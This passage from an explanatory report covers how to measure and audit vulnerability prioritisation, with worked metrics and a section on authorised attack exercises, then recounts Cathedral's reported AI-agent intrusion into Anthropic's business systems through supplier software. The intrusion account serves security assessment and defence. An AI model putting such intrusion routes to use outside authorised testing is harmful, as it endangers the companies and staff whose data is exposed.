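The number of repairs is a poor measure of whether the ranking works, because a team can raise it by fixing easy flaws. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, but that total doesn't indicate whether the most dangerous ones were fixed first. The share of repairs finished on time is a better measure, although a team can improve it by labelling exposed machines as internal. Average repair time usually leaves out flaws that are still open, which may be the worst ones.

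Smolenski recommends measuring the *average window of exposure*, the average time from when an exploitable flaw appears in a company's own systems until someone confirms the repair. This reflects the real danger better than counting from the day of disclosure, but the starting date is often impossible to establish.

A more practical measure is the time from the first public evidence of exploitation to the repair of the last affected machine. If the team agrees beforehand which sources count as evidence, such as CISA, VulnCheck and the supplier, it can't choose the start date later. Someone outside the team should confirm the end date with a scan.

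Suppose a company had ten exploited flaws in one quarter. It repaired seven of them in 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 12 days, and the other three are still open after 40, 55 and 80 days. The average for the finished repairs is 39 ÷ 7, or 5.6 days, which looks excellent. The average for all ten is at least (39 + 175) ÷ 10, or 21.4 days, and it will keep rising until the company repairs the last three. The median of 7.5 days also doesn't show how long those three have been open, so the company should report its oldest open cases as well.

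A second measure is the share of break-ins that began with a deferred flaw. Suppose the same company has 20 break-ins in a year and investigators find that six of them, or 30%, began this way. The share alone can be misleading. If the company stopped all the phishing attacks that caused the other 14, the share would rise to 100% without any change in the ranking.

Comparing the six break-ins with the number the company expected is more useful. If it had deferred 2,000 flaws and estimated a 0.05% yearly chance of a break-in through each, it expected one break-in a year. If those estimates were right and the break-ins were independent, the chance of six or more would be less than one in a thousand. Either the estimates were much too low or the break-ins had a common cause, such as a failed barrier, and both are good reasons to rank the deferred flaws again.

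Most companies have too few known break-ins to check their ranking this way. If none of a company's three known break-ins began with a flaw it had deferred, the true share of such break-ins could still plausibly be as high as 63%. Break-ins by spies may also go undetected.

Software teams can evaluate the order of their repairs before any attack happens. Omondi scores an upgrade plan by how early it fixes flaws in the KEV catalog. In a plan with *n* steps, a KEV flaw fixed at step *r* scores (*n* − *r* + 1) ÷ *n*, and the plan's score is the average over all such flaws. A ten-step plan that fixes two KEV flaws at steps 1 and 6 scores (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75. Omondi's best planner scored 0.997 on the npm projects, compared with an average of 0.663 for random orderings.

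Someone can also game this score by adding pointless upgrades to a plan. Adding ten to the end of the ten-step plan raises its score from 0.75 to 0.875, so an auditor should compare only plans of similar length. Omondi's planner also produces a certificate that lists which upgrade fixes which flaw, and an outsider can use it to check that the plan covers every flaw with a known fix. The other 109 of the 1,046 flaws had no known fix, and the certificate doesn't prove that anyone installed the upgrades.

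### A random audit of deferred flaws

An audit can find bad deferrals before an attacker does. The auditor should draw the sample from the scanner's raw results, since a team that supplies its own list can leave out embarrassing cases. For each flaw in the sample, a second analyst answers the ranking questions without seeing the original answers. The auditor also tests whether the isolation works and checks whether the named owner knows about the flaw.

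Analysts often disagree about details, as NIST's inspector general found, so the audit should count only disagreements that would change the deadline. Suppose an operator has 12,000 deferred flaws, and the auditor checks 60 and finds three that needed a much earlier repair. That 5% rate suggests about 600 bad deferrals in total, although the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 120 to 1,700. If the auditor finds none in 60, the operator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the deferrals are wrong.

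An error rate of even 1% would be too high if the errors were all on the servers that hold secret weights. A random sample of 60 deferred flaws would probably include few or none from those servers, so the auditor should check every deferral there and sample the rest at random.

### An authorised attack exercise

In an attack exercise, an operator hires people to break into its systems under agreed rules. This can reveal combinations of flaws and forgotten connections that an audit of individual records would miss. The testers need a specific goal, such as copying a harmless file stored beside the model weights. The rules should cover which systems and data they may touch, how to stop the exercise, and which suppliers have agreed to take part. Some exercises should start from an ordinary employee's account, because attackers often steal one.

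Afterwards, the operator should check the repair queue for every flaw the testers used. If the team had deferred the flaw, the ranking may have been wrong. If the repair was overdue, the ranking was right but nobody followed it. If the flaw wasn't in the queue, either the inventory is the problem or the flaw was new to everyone. Each case needs a different correction, so a report that only lists the successful attacks omits much of what the operator could learn from the exercise.

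A successful exercise proves that a route of attack existed, but not that attackers are likely to use it. The Next Web (2026) makes this distinction in its report on Mythos and classified US networks, where a test demonstrated speed but was not evidence of a real breach. A failed exercise proves even less, because a state could spend far longer looking for a route.

### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

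In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral was working under a programme that lets outside researchers test Anthropic's systems. The agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, HR and IT. Cathedral says they reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

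Anthropic confirms that Cathedral reached a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems but says it never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic also says that its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that its staff cut off access the same day. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software. Both companies could be right about the timing if the 12 hours cover only the attempt that worked.

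Cathedral and Anthropic disagree more about what the intrusion means. Cathedral's draft report describes a serious gap between new methods of attack and the defences around sensitive American technology. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, broke some of the programme's rules and didn't disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replies that it accessed as little data as possible. Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic has a reputation to protect, so an outside opinion is useful. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Washington Post. He thought the problem was real and common to many companies, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better (凤凰网, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*, 2026).

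This doesn't prove that Anthropic ranked its flaws badly, because neither the software nor the flaws have been named. If Anthropic knew about the flaws and put off fixing them, its ranking may have been at fault. But Anthropic disabled the software until the suppliers confirmed a fix, which suggests that no patch was available beforehand. In that case, the decision that mattered was how much data to let the software reach.

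Ranking business systems below model weights is still reasonable, since losing the weights would do far more damage and, by Anthropic's account, the intruders never got near them. But it would be a mistake to count only the direct damage, because salary details could help a foreign state decide whom to bribe, and Slack messages could reveal a training method. Information from a supplier has already helped outsiders reach a restricted model, Claude Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group guessed the model's location partly from Anthropic's naming habits, which it had learned from the Mercor breach.

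Suppose, with invented figures, that Operator A from the earlier example has a 5% yearly chance of a break-in to its business systems, which would cause $5 million in direct damage. The expected direct loss is $250,000 a year. If 2% of such break-ins led to the theft of weights worth $500 million, that would add $500,000. If 20% exposed a training method worth $100 million, that would add $1 million. The total of $1.75 million is seven times the direct loss. The business systems would then rank sixth on Operator A's list, above the cooling controls but well below the spare copies of the weights.

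Operator A could reduce most of that loss without moving HR software to the top of its queue. It could keep research discussions out of tools that other applications can read and require separate accounts for the systems that hold the weights.
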